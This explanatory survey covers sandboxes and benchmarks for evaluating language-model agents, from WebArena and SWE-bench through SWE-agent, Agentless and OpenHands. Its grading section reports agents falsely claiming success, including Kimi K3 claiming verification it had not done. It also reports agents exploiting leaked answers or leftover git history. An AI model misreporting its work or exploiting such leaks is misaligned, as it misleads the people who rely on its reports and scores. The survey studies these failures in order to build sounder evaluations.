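# Sandbox environments for evaluating language-model agents on coding, web browsing and coordination

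## What an agent, a sandbox and a benchmark are

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in steps, running commands, editing files or using a web browser. An evaluation sandbox is an isolated computer where the agent works while other software records each step and checks the result. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Researchers and companies use sandboxes to measure how often agents finish realistic jobs, such as repairing a bug in an open-source project or changing an order on a shopping site. OpenHands, an open-source platform first called OpenDevin, covers an unusually wide range of these jobs, with coding, browsing and cooperation between agents behind one interface. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports its agents' results on fifteen benchmarks.

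### The loop

An agent runs in a loop. The model receives a prompt, which is text containing its instructions and the history of the task so far. It responds with either a final message or a request for an action, which is something for the environment to do, such as run a command. If the model requests an action, the program around it carries out the action, adds the environment's output, called an observation, to the history, and sends the longer text back to the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, summarizes it as a while-loop that alternates between model calls and tool calls.

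Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a small program that calculates shipping costs. The agent's first action is to run the program's tests. The observation shows that one test failed because the program charged shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros, although orders of 50 euros or more should ship free. The agent then opens the file, and the observation shows a line that waives the charge only when the total is greater than 50. In its third action, the agent changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". In its fourth, it runs the tests again, and they all pass. The model then writes a message saying it has fixed the bug, and the loop stops.

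The model can take its first step into account at the fourth only because the first is still in the prompt. Bolin explains that each new prompt in Codex begins with the whole previous prompt, so a long task produces a very long text. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call, and Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. The full record of one attempt at a task is called a trajectory. OpenHands keeps its record as an event stream, a time-ordered log that users, agents and tools share.

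### The model and the harness

The harness, which many sources call a scaffold, is the program around the model. It supplies the prompts and tools, manages the history and runs the loop. An agent is the model and the harness together. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent formally as a pair (*m*, *h*), where *m* is the model and the harness *h* consists of three procedures: one selects what the model sees, another executes its actions and updates the state, and the third ends the attempt. Under this definition, a benchmark score is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the trajectory the pair produces, so it cannot be attributed to the model alone.

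A case in *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction. The researchers gave the model Kimi K3 the same image-editing task in two harnesses, PI and openJiuwen. In both runs, the model started the image editor GIMP with a command that lacked a closing instruction, which left GIMP waiting for input indefinitely. PI's command line has no default time limit, so the model received no response and the run sat idle until the 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen's command line stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout. The model then worked out what had gone wrong, found that GIMP had already written the image, checked it and passed, all within 11 minutes. It was partly lucky that the image had been saved before the command got stuck. Still, the failure under PI is poor evidence about Kimi K3's ability to recover from an error, because the model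 received no sign that an error had occurred.

Such differences can add up to a large gap in scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software, in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. To isolate the harness's effect, researchers need a matched comparison, in which two harnesses run the same model on the same tasks. Even then the score may change by chance, because a model rarely produces the same trajectory twice. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) therefore compares each change of harness with a rerun of the same model, harness and tasks. If the rerun changes the score as much as the new harness does, there is no good reason to attribute the change to the harness.

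### Why the actions run in a sandbox

An agent that can run any command might delete the wrong folder, so OpenHands, built by Wang and colleagues, starts a separate Docker container for every task session. A container is an isolated set of processes with its own files, but it shares the host computer's kernel (the core of the operating system). Docker is the usual tool for making one. A small server inside the container receives each action, runs it in a command line, a Python session or a browser, and returns the result. A mistaken command can damage the container and any host folder the user has connected to it for the agent to work on, but it leaves the rest of the host alone. Other kinds of isolation can be stricter or looser than a container.

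Besides protecting the host, a sandbox used for evaluation should start every attempt from the same state. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic engineers report that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history, the record of earlier changes to the code, left behind by previous attempts. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) cite a worse leak in KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors. The correct answers stayed in the processor's memory, and an agent's code could fetch them by reading past the end of its own data. Their checklist asks benchmark builders to clear all leftover data before each task, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and freeze the environment on release, which rules out relying on websites that keep changing. Shared conditions can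 also lower a score. If several attempts fail together because the machine they share runs out of memory, those failures are weak evidence of the agent's ability.

After the agent stops, the sandbox's files, databases and running programs remain as the agent left them, so a grader can inspect them.

### Tasks, environments and graders

An agent benchmark has three parts: a task, an environment and a grader. The task is an instruction with a definition of success. The environment is the sandbox and the files, websites and tools inside it. The grader is the program, or sometimes the model, that checks whether the agent succeeded. In SWE-bench, one of the coding benchmarks in OpenHands, the task is a bug report or feature request from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the environment contains the project's code. After the agent edits the code, the grader runs tests on it, including tests that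 human developers added when they fixed the same problem.

Zhu and colleagues require that an agent be able to solve a benchmark's task if and only if it has the skill being tested, and that the grader accept a result if and only if the agent did the task. Their clearest counterexample is τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change, and the agent should refuse them. The grader did not distinguish refusing from doing nothing, so an agent that only returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

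That is a flaw in checking the final state, but relying on the agent's own report is much worse. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by telling the customer that it has booked the flight, but the task succeeds only if the airline's database contains a reservation. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 trajectories from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and looked for failed attempts in which the agent claimed success. These made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. The simulated customer in telecom can also check the state, which may reduce false reports, but one such domain is not enough to establish the cause.

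Agents also make false reports in other settings. Li and colleagues read all 45 failed attempts by Kimi K3 in openJiuwen on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. One task required a game-console chip design whose video output matched a reference exactly. The agent compared two different frames, found no mismatch and reported a perfect result, but the grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control a robot, GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 in 34.2% or 26.8%, depending on the setup. Because these rates vary so much, no standard correction could turn agents' own reports into a usable success rate.

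Having another model judge the trajectory does not obviously help. Advani tried five models as judges on τ²-bench, with several sets of instructions. None scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to take confident closing language as a sign that the agent had finished.

Final-state grading can also miss false reports. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a task that asked an agent to deliver some audio clips and report accurately whether they had arrived. In two recorded attempts, the delivery tool rejected the request. One agent apologized and the other said it had delivered the clips, but both received the same reward because the grader did not check their messages. Anthropic advises builders to grade what an agent produced rather than how it got there, since agents often find valid approaches that nobody foresaw. That is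 sensible, but when a task requires honest reporting, the agent's final message is part of what it produced and should be graded too.

### How much a success rate can tell

The usual summary of a benchmark run is the success rate *p*, the share of its *n* tasks that the grader accepts. Coding tests often call it the resolve rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks that the builders might have chosen. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, it is

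√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

Wang and colleagues report that OpenHands, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resolved 26% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. The standard error is √(0.26 × 0.74 / 300), or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 21% to 31%. Three other systems in the comparison scored 26.3%, 26.7% and 27.3%. The highest of these scores is 1.3 points above that of OpenHands, a difference of four tasks, which is too small to rank the four systems.

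The gap between two scores is less certain than either score, because both vary. Assuming the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For scores of 26% and 27.3%, that is about 3.6 points, so the gap would have to be roughly 7 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Running both systems on the same tasks allows a more sensitive test, because neither can score higher just by getting easier tasks. A paired test compares the two systems task by task. Tasks that both solve or both fail contribute no difference, so the result depends on the tasks that only one system solves. Suppose both systems solve 51 of the 300 tasks, the first alone solves another 27, and the second alone solves another 31. Their scores are again 26% and 27.3%, but the standard error of the difference falls from 3.6 points to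 about 2.5. A gap of 5 points would now be convincing, though a gap of 1.3 points still would not be.

Those invented numbers are about typical. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, studied more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is close to the ordinary standard error of one score. Wang also found that rerunning a model on the same task usually contributes more noise than the choice of tasks, so averaging several attempts at each task reduces the noise substantially. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 11 points with an unpaired test, 8 with a paired one, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

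Few agent benchmarks have enough tasks to detect small differences in a single run. Miller calculates that detecting a true 3-point difference four times out of five takes about 969 questions, even with a paired test and no noise from reruns. Li and colleagues used 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, with one counted run per task. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of them in the OpenHands harness and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In the PI harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. By the unpaired formula, the standard error of each difference is between 8 and 9 percentage points. GPT's 30-point lead in PI is far too large to attribute to chance, but Claude's 8-point lead in OpenHands could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the harness changes the size of the gap is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes which model is ahead.

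The simple formula can also make a score look more precise than it is, because it assumes that the tasks are independent. When questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text, Miller finds that the correct standard error can be three times the simple one. Coding tests that draw many tasks from the same few projects probably have this problem to some extent.

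## To early 2024: the first working environments and the first interfaces built for models

Most early tests of language models graded text. The model answered an exam question or wrote a short function, and the tester compared the answer with a key or ran the function on a few inputs. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *WebArena* that many early tests of web skills also graded text, by comparing the actions a model proposed with a reference list. If the listed actions reached a page through a menu, an agent that reached the same page through the search box lost credit. The alternative is to let the agent act in a running system and then check what it achieved. Researchers who trained agents by trial and error were already doing this in 2017, on very small web pages.

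### Small pages with built-in rewards

*Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) introduced MiniWoB++, which added harder tasks to MiniWoB, a collection from the year before. Each task is a synthetic web page of 160 by 210 pixels with an instruction, such as to forward Bob's message to Alice. The agent receives the page's DOM tree, the nested outline of elements that a browser builds from the page's code. It can click an element or type text copied from the instruction. Liu and colleagues turned off all partial rewards, so the environment returns +1 at the end if the agent completed the task correctly and −1 otherwise. The average reward is therefore 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the success rate.

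These agents were neural networks that learned from the rewards, not language models, and an untrained network clicking at random almost never earns a reward. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded people doing each task and extracted loose workflows from the recordings, such as click an email title, click "Forward", type an address, click "Send". During training, the agent explored only actions that fitted a workflow. They compared this agent with one that first imitated the recordings and then learned from rewards. When the task was to tick up to six named checkboxes, the imitating agent succeeded in 98% of attempts and the workflow-guided agent in all of them. With 5 to 12 boxes, the imitating agent never succeeded, while the workflow-guided agent succeeded in 84% of attempts. The imitating agent tended to press "Submit" too early, probably because every recording included that click while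 the other steps varied.

A synthetic page makes grading simple because whoever wrote the page also decided what counts as success. Scores are still hard to compare across studies, which use different tasks and rewards. Liu and colleagues used only 40 of the 80 public MiniWoB tasks, leaving out those that needed actions such as dragging. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) leaves out tasks that involve typing and gives a smaller reward for slower success. In *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022), humans and agents attempted the tasks with the same keyboard and mouse, and the agents learned partly from recordings of the humans.

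### Copies of real websites

Zhou and colleagues wanted tasks closer to ordinary web use. Live sites were unsuitable because they change without notice and often block automated visitors. After reviewing about 200 examples from their own browsing histories, the researchers chose four kinds of site: a shop, a discussion forum, a site where programmers develop software together, and the management pages of an online store. For each kind they installed real open-source software and filled it with data. The shop sells about 90,000 products, the forum holds 127,390 posts sampled from Reddit, and the developer site runs GitLab with 300 code repositories. The agent can also use a map of the northeastern United States, an offline copy of the English Wikipedia, a calculator and a notepad. Each site opens with a user already logged in who has a history on the site. The shopper, for instance, has placed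 more than 35 orders over two years.

Every website comes as a Docker image, a stored template from which Docker starts containers, and the image includes the site's database. If an agent deletes a post or creates an account, the tester deletes the container and starts a new one from the same image. This reset takes between a few seconds and a minute. Tasks that only require looking something up do not need one.

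Agents can receive a page as a screenshot, as its DOM tree or as an accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is a shorter text outline of the page's elements, originally made for screen readers. Zhou and colleagues gave their own agents the accessibility tree, with a number in front of each element. If the outline lists "[1582] Add to Cart", the agent presses the button by writing *click [1582]*, so it does not have to locate the button on the screen.

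The 812 tasks come from 241 templates with replaceable parts. One template asks for an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, and each choice of sites makes a new task. The method of grading depends on what the task should produce:

- For a question, the grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Some answers must match exactly, such as the name of the customer with the most cancellations. Others only have to contain certain text, such as a name and an email address. Where people might phrase the answer in many ways, as with a walking time of 2 hours 58 minutes, GPT-4 judges whether the two answers mean the same.
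- For a request to open a page, the grader checks the address where the agent stopped.
- For a request to change something, the grader inspects the site itself. One task is to ask on the forum whether the user needs a car in New York. The grader finds the newest post, checks from its address that it is in the New York section, and checks that the text contains the words "a car in NYC".

Advani found that model judges were poor at spotting false claims of success, but GPT-4's task in WebArena is much narrower because its prompt includes the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. The rule that an answer need only contain the right text looks weaker, since an agent that listed five customers would pass if one of them was correct. Researchers later repaired some of WebArena's checks.

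The best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, and the best GPT-3.5 agent completed 8.75%. To measure human performance, Zhou and colleagues took one task from each of 170 templates and gave them to five graduate students in computer science, who completed 78.24% and needed 110 seconds on average. About half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or leaving part of it undone. The standard error of the human score is about 3 points, which is small compared with the 64-point gap between the students and the best agent. The choice of computer science students may matter more because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, an average user may not know what a merge request is.

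Removing one sentence from the original prompt raised GPT-4's score on WebArena from 11.70% to 14.41%. Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not list, and the agent should answer "N/A". The sentence told the model to give that answer if it believed a task was impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Based on the published percentages, it got 28 of the 36 impossible tasks and 67 of the 776 possible ones right with the sentence, and 16 impossible and 101 possible ones right without it. Removing the sentence therefore made GPT-4 much worse at recognizing impossible requests, and a user who cared about false answers might reasonably prefer the original prompt.

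Tasks from the same template can differ a lot in difficulty. Of the 61 templates on which the GPT models had some success, GPT-4 solved every version of only four. For example, copying one named repository took a few clicks, while copying all of Facebook's repositories meant repeating those clicks many times.

### Repairs to real software

Software projects are a ready source of checkable tasks because developers already write tests for their own fixes. On GitHub, users report problems as issues. Developers propose sets of changes, called pull requests, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests.

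For each candidate task, the researchers ran the updated tests twice, once on the old code and once after applying the developer's repair. They discarded a task if the software did not install or if no test changed from failing to passing. They also discarded tasks whose tests used a function introduced by the repair, because nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, of which 850 come from the web framework Django.

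The grader gets two lists of tests from the two runs. Fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed after the repair, so they check whether a new solution fixes the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests passed both times, so they check whether it breaks anything that used to work. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and the median task has 51 more tests that check existing behavior.

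A model receives the issue and the old code, but not the updated tests. It produces a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. The grader restores the old code, installs it, applies the updated tests and then applies the patch. If the patch cannot be applied, the grader tries to correct its formatting and applies it again. It then runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and a test with no result counts as a failure.

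With this method, a repair can look nothing like the developer's and still pass, as long as it behaves correctly under the tests. Its weakness is that developers did not write those tests to grade other people's solutions. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team later released a checked subset because some tests were too specific and some issues too vague, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024).

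In the first experiments, the models could not take any actions. An average project in SWE-bench has 438,000 lines of code, far more than a context window could hold, so Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to select some files. The model read them and wrote one patch, without running anything. Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of the issues. Scores were low partly because of the search. When the selection was limited to 27,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), in almost half the cases the search found none of the files that needed editing.

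Better search would not have been enough, though. When given exactly the files that the developer had edited, Claude 2 resolved only 4.8% of tasks. When those files were also cut down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side, it resolved 5.9%. Some of the difficulty was clerical, as only 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied to the code in the ordinary setting. Jimenez and colleagues compared the models with the developers' own repairs, which by construction pass every test, so the benchmark shows that people can solve each task but doesn't measure how often a given programmer would.

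### Questions that take many steps to answer

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier et al., 2023) returned to grading a short text answer, but with questions that a model could hardly answer without acting. An easy one asks how many patients enrolled in a clinical trial of acne, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health (the answer is 90). A hard one starts from a NASA picture of two astronauts. The agent must identify the one who looks smaller, find his astronaut group, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space and for how many minutes. Other questions come with a spreadsheet, an image or an audio file.

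The 466 questions fall into three levels, based on how many steps and tools the human question-writers needed. Level 1 takes at most about 5 steps and one tool, level 2 takes roughly 5 to 10 steps and several tools, and level 3 has no limit on either. Each question has one correct answer, usually a number or a few words, and the grader requires a nearly exact match after standardizing the format. Mialon and colleagues published the answers to 166 questions and withheld the answers to the other 300 for a public ranking.

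GAIA sends agents to the real web instead of supplying websites, out of concern that a closed environment mainly measures how well an assistant has learned that environment's tools. This conflicts with the later advice of Zhu and colleagues to freeze everything on release. Dates in the questions, such as "as of August 2023", reduce the problem of changing web pages, but a site can still remove a page. GAIA also grades only the answer and not how the agent reached it, which seems acceptable for an answer like "White; 5876" that an agent is very unlikely to guess.

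People answered 92% of the questions correctly, taking about 6 minutes for the simplest (level 1) and 17 for the most complex (level 3). GPT-4 with plugins, add-on tools for tasks such as browsing, answered 15% correctly. It scored below 30% on level 1 and zero on level 3. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the best agent in one set of tests answered 64.8% of 165 public questions correctly.

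### Writing code instead of filling in a form

These tests leave open how a model should express its actions. A common method in 2023 was the fixed tool call, in which the model named one tool and its inputs, either in JSON (a structured text format) or in a set phrase, and the harness ran that tool. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed CodeAct, a method that has the model write a short Python program instead. The harness runs the program and returns its output or error message as the observation.

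Suppose an agent must find the cheapest of ten foreign suppliers, with one tool for looking up a price and another for converting currencies. If each action is a single tool call, the agent needs twenty actions, and the model has to copy each price from one call into the next. In Python, one loop can call both tools for every supplier, store the results and pick the lowest price. The CodeAct paper gives two further reasons for using code. Models saw a great deal of Python in training, so they should make fewer mistakes in it than in an invented format. A program can also use existing software packages that nobody has turned into tools.

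Wang and colleagues tested 17 models in two experiments. In the first, every task needed only one tool call, so code could not benefit from loops or stored results. Code worked better for some models and JSON for others. Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, made the correct call 38.1% of the time in code and 8.5% in JSON. The newer of two GPT-4 versions was correct 76.7% of the time in code and 82.7% in JSON. The researchers suggest that companies may have trained their closed models specifically to produce JSON.

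The second experiment used 82 new tasks, most of which required several calls to several tools. The same GPT-4 version solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with set phrases and 52.4% with JSON. It took 5.5 turns on average with code and more than 7.5 with either alternative. The 21-point difference between code and set phrases has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

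The evidence for other models is weaker. Code was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models, though two of those were three-way ties, at 4.9% and at zero. No open model exceeded 16% in any format. Claude Instant solved 31.7% with JSON but 20.7% with code. The experiment also stopped each attempt after ten turns, which favors a format that does more in each turn. With a higher limit, the gap in success might have been smaller, although the fixed calls would still have taken longer.

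### Commands designed for a model

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argues that the ordinary command line suits models badly, even though they saw its commands often in training. A command that prints a file can fill the context window with irrelevant lines. Changing several lines with *sed*, a standard editing command, requires fiddly arguments, and the command prints nothing afterwards, so the model needs another step to check whether the edit worked. People use code editors to avoid such trouble. Yang and colleagues reasoned that models need their own equivalent, which they called an agent-computer interface.

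Their agent, SWE-agent, adds a small set of commands to the command line:

- *open* shows 100 lines of a file at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. Other commands scroll or jump to a given line.
- The search commands look for a file name, or for text within a file or folder, and return a short list of matches. If there are more than 50, the agent gets no list, only a suggestion to search more narrowly.
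- *edit* replaces a range of lines and immediately shows the result. First, a program called a linter checks the new code for syntax errors. If it finds one, SWE-agent undoes the edit and shows the model the error, the attempted version and the original.

SWE-agent also shortens the history. It keeps the last five observations in full and reduces each earlier one to a single line.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 286 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, or 12.47%. The best earlier system, which did not act in an environment, had resolved 3.8%. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, SWE-agent resolved 18.0% with a worked example in its prompt and 16.3% without one. An agent using the same model with only the plain command line resolved 11.0% with the example and 7.3% without it. The interface therefore added 7 points with the example and 9 without it, a large improvement in either case. Yang and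 colleagues cite a gain of 10.7 points in their introduction, but that figure compares SWE-agent with the example to the plain agent without it.

The researchers also changed one part of SWE-agent at a time, a method called ablation, again using GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite:

| Version of SWE-agent | Resolved (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0 | – |
| No *edit* command | 10.3 | −7.7 |
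| *edit* without the syntax check | 15.0 | −3.0 |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0 | −6.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7 | −2.3 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7 | −5.3 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3 | −3.7 |
| Full history kept | 15.0 | −3.0 |
| No worked example | 16.3 | −1.7 |

With 300 tasks, the standard error of each difference is probably about 2.2 points, so a drop of less than about 4 points could be due to chance. The edit command, the style of search and the limit on how much of a file the model sees probably do matter. The table gives much weaker evidence that the syntax check, the shortened history and the worked example matter.

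The result for search is the best evidence that models need different tools from people. An interface that showed matches one at a time, with "next" and "previous" commands like those in popular code editors, scored 3.7 points lower than one with no special search commands, though a difference that small could be due to chance. A person would normally stop well before seeing every match, but Yang and colleagues found that agents tended to keep using "next" until they had seen them all, which used up their budget or their context window.

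The trajectories also suggest why a syntax check might help, though the score alone does not prove that it does. In just over half of the full benchmark's trajectories, the linter rejected at least one edit. Agents that tried to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but 57.2% of the time after one rejected edit. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) treats interfaces like SWE-agent's as a temporary measure until developers redesign software itself for machine users.

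### One task from issue to graded patch

Yang and colleagues print a complete trajectory for an issue in requests, a Python library that programs use to fetch web pages. Every web request includes a method, usually GET. The user who reported the issue had a program that supplied the method as bytes, a raw form of text that Python displays as b'GET'. A line in sessions.py converted the method to ordinary text, but under Python 3 the conversion kept the letter b and the quotation marks. The library then sent the server a method that does not exist, and the server returned "404 Not Found".

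SWE-agent, running GPT-4 Turbo, began by searching for sessions.py and found two copies. The model chose the one outside the "build" folder because the other was probably generated automatically. It opened the file, but the first 100 of the 671 lines did not include the conversion, so it searched the file for the name of the converting function, *builtin_str*. The matches were on lines 16 and 428. The agent jumped to line 428, saw the faulty conversion and inserted a comment and these two lines above it:

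```python
if isinstance(method, bytes):
    method = method.decode('ascii')
```

If the method arrives as bytes, the second line turns it into the plain text GET, so the old conversion does no harm. The linter found no errors, and the viewer displayed the new version. The agent then wrote and ran a short script that sent a request with b'GET' to a public test site. It received status 200, which means success. The agent deleted the script and submitted its work, and the harness collected the changes to sessions.py into a patch.

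The agent's check was incomplete. The model wrote in its first message that it should reproduce the problem, but it wrote the script to do so only after changing the code. It therefore had no failing run to compare with, and the script's success did not show that the edit had fixed the problem. The check also relied on a live website, so an outage could have made a correct repair look wrong.

SWE-bench's grader does not have the first of these gaps, because the benchmark's builders had already confirmed that the fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code. The grader applied the agent's patch and the updated tests to a fresh copy of that code. The tests passed, so the task counted as resolved. The developer's repair instead replaced the conversion with *to_native_string*, a function the library already contained and sessions.py already imported. The tests cannot detect whether a repair reuses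 existing functions. Yang and colleagues judge that the two repairs behave identically, but note that ignoring existing functions can make code harder to maintain.

### A fixed sequence instead of free choice

CodeAct and SWE-agent both let the model decide what to do next. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) questioned whether repairing software requires that freedom. They argue that tools need carefully designed inputs and outputs, and that a model that misuses them wastes tool calls and may do worse. They add that an agent with so many possible actions and few checks on its choices is easily confused. It may take 30 or 40 turns, making it hard for a developer to find the one where it went wrong. They also say that models are bad at recognizing misleading information, so one mistaken step can affect everything that follows.

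Their system, Agentless, calls a model many times but always in the same order:

1. **Locating.** The model sees the issue and an outline of the project's folders and files, and lists the files most likely to need changes. A separate search adds files whose contents resemble the issue. The model then sees only the names of the classes and functions in those files and picks the relevant ones. After reading their code, it narrows the choice to specific places to edit.
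2. **Repairing.** The model reads the code at those places and writes several alternative patches.
3. **Checking.** The model writes several tests meant to reproduce the reported problem, and Agentless runs them on the old code to select one. It then runs that test and the project's existing tests on the patches, ranks them and submits the best.

In Agentless, the model never chooses the next phase or operates a tool. The system resolved 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite (32.0%) for an average of $0.70 per issue, which Xia and colleagues report was the highest score of any open-source system at the time. They also sorted the 300 issues by hand and found that 4.3% already contained the exact repair, which would have helped any system that read them.

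The score shows that a simple procedure could compete with the agents of 2024. It is weaker evidence that letting those agents choose their own steps held them back. SWE-agent scored 18% with GPT-4 Turbo, while Agentless used the newer GPT-4o. Agentless also writes several patches and uses tests to choose among them, whereas SWE-agent submits the result of a single attempt. An agent that chose its own steps could also make several attempts and select among them in the same way.

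SWE-agent's failures offer some support for Xia and colleagues' concern about mistakes that build on each other. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the unresolved attempts on SWE-bench Lite by cause, after finding that it agreed with their own labels 87% of the time. It attributed 23.4% of the failures to a series of failed edits, but 52.0% to repairs that were wrong or too narrow. A fixed order of steps does not by itself prevent such repairs, though generating several patches and testing them might.

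The fixed order also works only if every task needs much the same steps. Repairing a reported bug nearly always involves finding the code, changing it and testing the change. One WebArena task instead requires the agent to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locate them on the map, plan an efficient route through them and write it into a file on the developer site. A programmer could write a fixed sequence of steps for that task, but it would be of little use for deleting a spammer's reviews from the shop.

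## July 2024: OpenHands puts the shell, Python and the browser on one event stream

WebArena gave its agents a browser and SWE-agent gave its agent a shell (a command line), but neither offered both. Programmers often need the two together, for example to look up an unfamiliar error message before changing the code. In July 2024, the first version of the OpenHands paper described a platform, then called OpenDevin, that put a shell, Python and a browser in the same sandbox. Devin, a commercial coding agent from Cognition, inspired the project, but Wang and colleagues describe a broader platform to which anyone can contribute agents and benchmarks.

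### From state to action

Someone who writes an agent for OpenHands mainly writes one function, *step*, which takes the current state and returns one action. The state contains the event stream so far, the running cost of model calls, and information about any delegation, in which one agent hands a subtask to another. OpenHands' *Agent Hub*, a guide for people who write agents, also lists items such as the number of steps taken, the last error, and whether the agent is running or paused.

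Wang and colleagues give the code for a minimal agent. Its *step* function builds a prompt from the history, calls a model and checks what kind of response came back. A shell command becomes one type of action, Python code becomes another, and any other text becomes a message. A separate component, the runtime, carries out the action and produces an observation.

If *s* is the state, *a* the action and *o* the observation at step *t*, the loop is

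*a*ₜ = step(*s*ₜ)
*o*ₜ = run(*a*ₜ)
*s*ₜ₊₁ = update(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ).

The state in OpenHands is only a record of what has happened. It does not contain the sandbox's files or running programs, so the same command can return different observations at different times. Saving the state lets a user resume a session with its history intact, but it does not restore a folder the agent has deleted.

Six types of action do most of the work:

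| Action | What the agent supplies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command | A command for the bash shell | The runtime runs it and returns the output |
| Python cell | A block of Python code | The runtime runs it in an interactive session and returns the result |
| Browser action | One or more browser commands | The runtime carries them out and returns the page |
| Message | Text | The user can read it, and the agent may wait for a reply |
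| Delegate | The name of another agent and its inputs | The other agent works on the subtask and returns a result |
| Finish | Any outputs | The agent's loop stops |

The list is short because OpenHands follows CodeAct in having the model act by writing code. Wang and colleagues add that such an agent can write a tool it lacks. Agents don't have to use all six types. The *action parser* documentation page for CodeActAgent, OpenHands' general agent, lists every type except the browser action. That version of the agent could still download a page with a shell command or Python, but it had to delegate any task that required clicking through a site.

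### Who writes to the stream

The parts of the loop communicate through the event stream, which OpenHands describes in its documentation as the backbone for all communication, rather than calling one another directly. A program called the controller runs the agent's *step* function and writes the resulting action to the stream. The runtime reads the action, carries it out and writes the observation. The controller reads the observation and updates the state. The user interface writes the user's messages to the same stream and displays what the other parts have written. A developer can therefore change the interface or the runtime without rewriting the agents.

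Each event has a number and a source, such as the user, an agent or the environment. An observation also carries the number of the action that caused it. In a version of OpenHands later than July 2024, the controller (*agent_controller.py*) writes an action for the runtime, then waits until an observation with the matching number arrives. If the user sends a message in the meantime, the controller adds it to the history, and the model reads it at the agent's next step.

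### The server inside the sandbox

The server in each session's container keeps open a bash shell, a browser, and an IPython server for running Python interactively, so one action can build on another. If the agent changes folders in the shell, its next command starts there, and a variable defined in one Python cell is still available in the next. The rest of OpenHands runs outside the container and exchanges actions and observations with the server through web requests.

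This arrangement was still unfinished in July 2024. In the first version of the paper, the default sandbox received commands over SSH, a way of logging in to another computer. It relied on a software library that sends text to a command line and waits for an expected response. Wang and colleagues considered this setup too unstable, and unsuitable for other kinds of sandbox, such as commercial cloud services. They planned to connect the sandbox through the event stream instead, and the revised paper describes the server that does this.

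OpenHands can install the server in almost any Docker image. OpenHands' *EventStream Runtime*, another documentation page, explains the steps:

1. The user chooses an image, such as a plain Ubuntu Linux system or one that a benchmark's builders supply.
2. OpenHands builds a new image from it, adding the server and the software the server needs.
3. OpenHands starts a container from the new image. The server opens a shell and loads any plugins the agent needs, such as the one for interactive Python.
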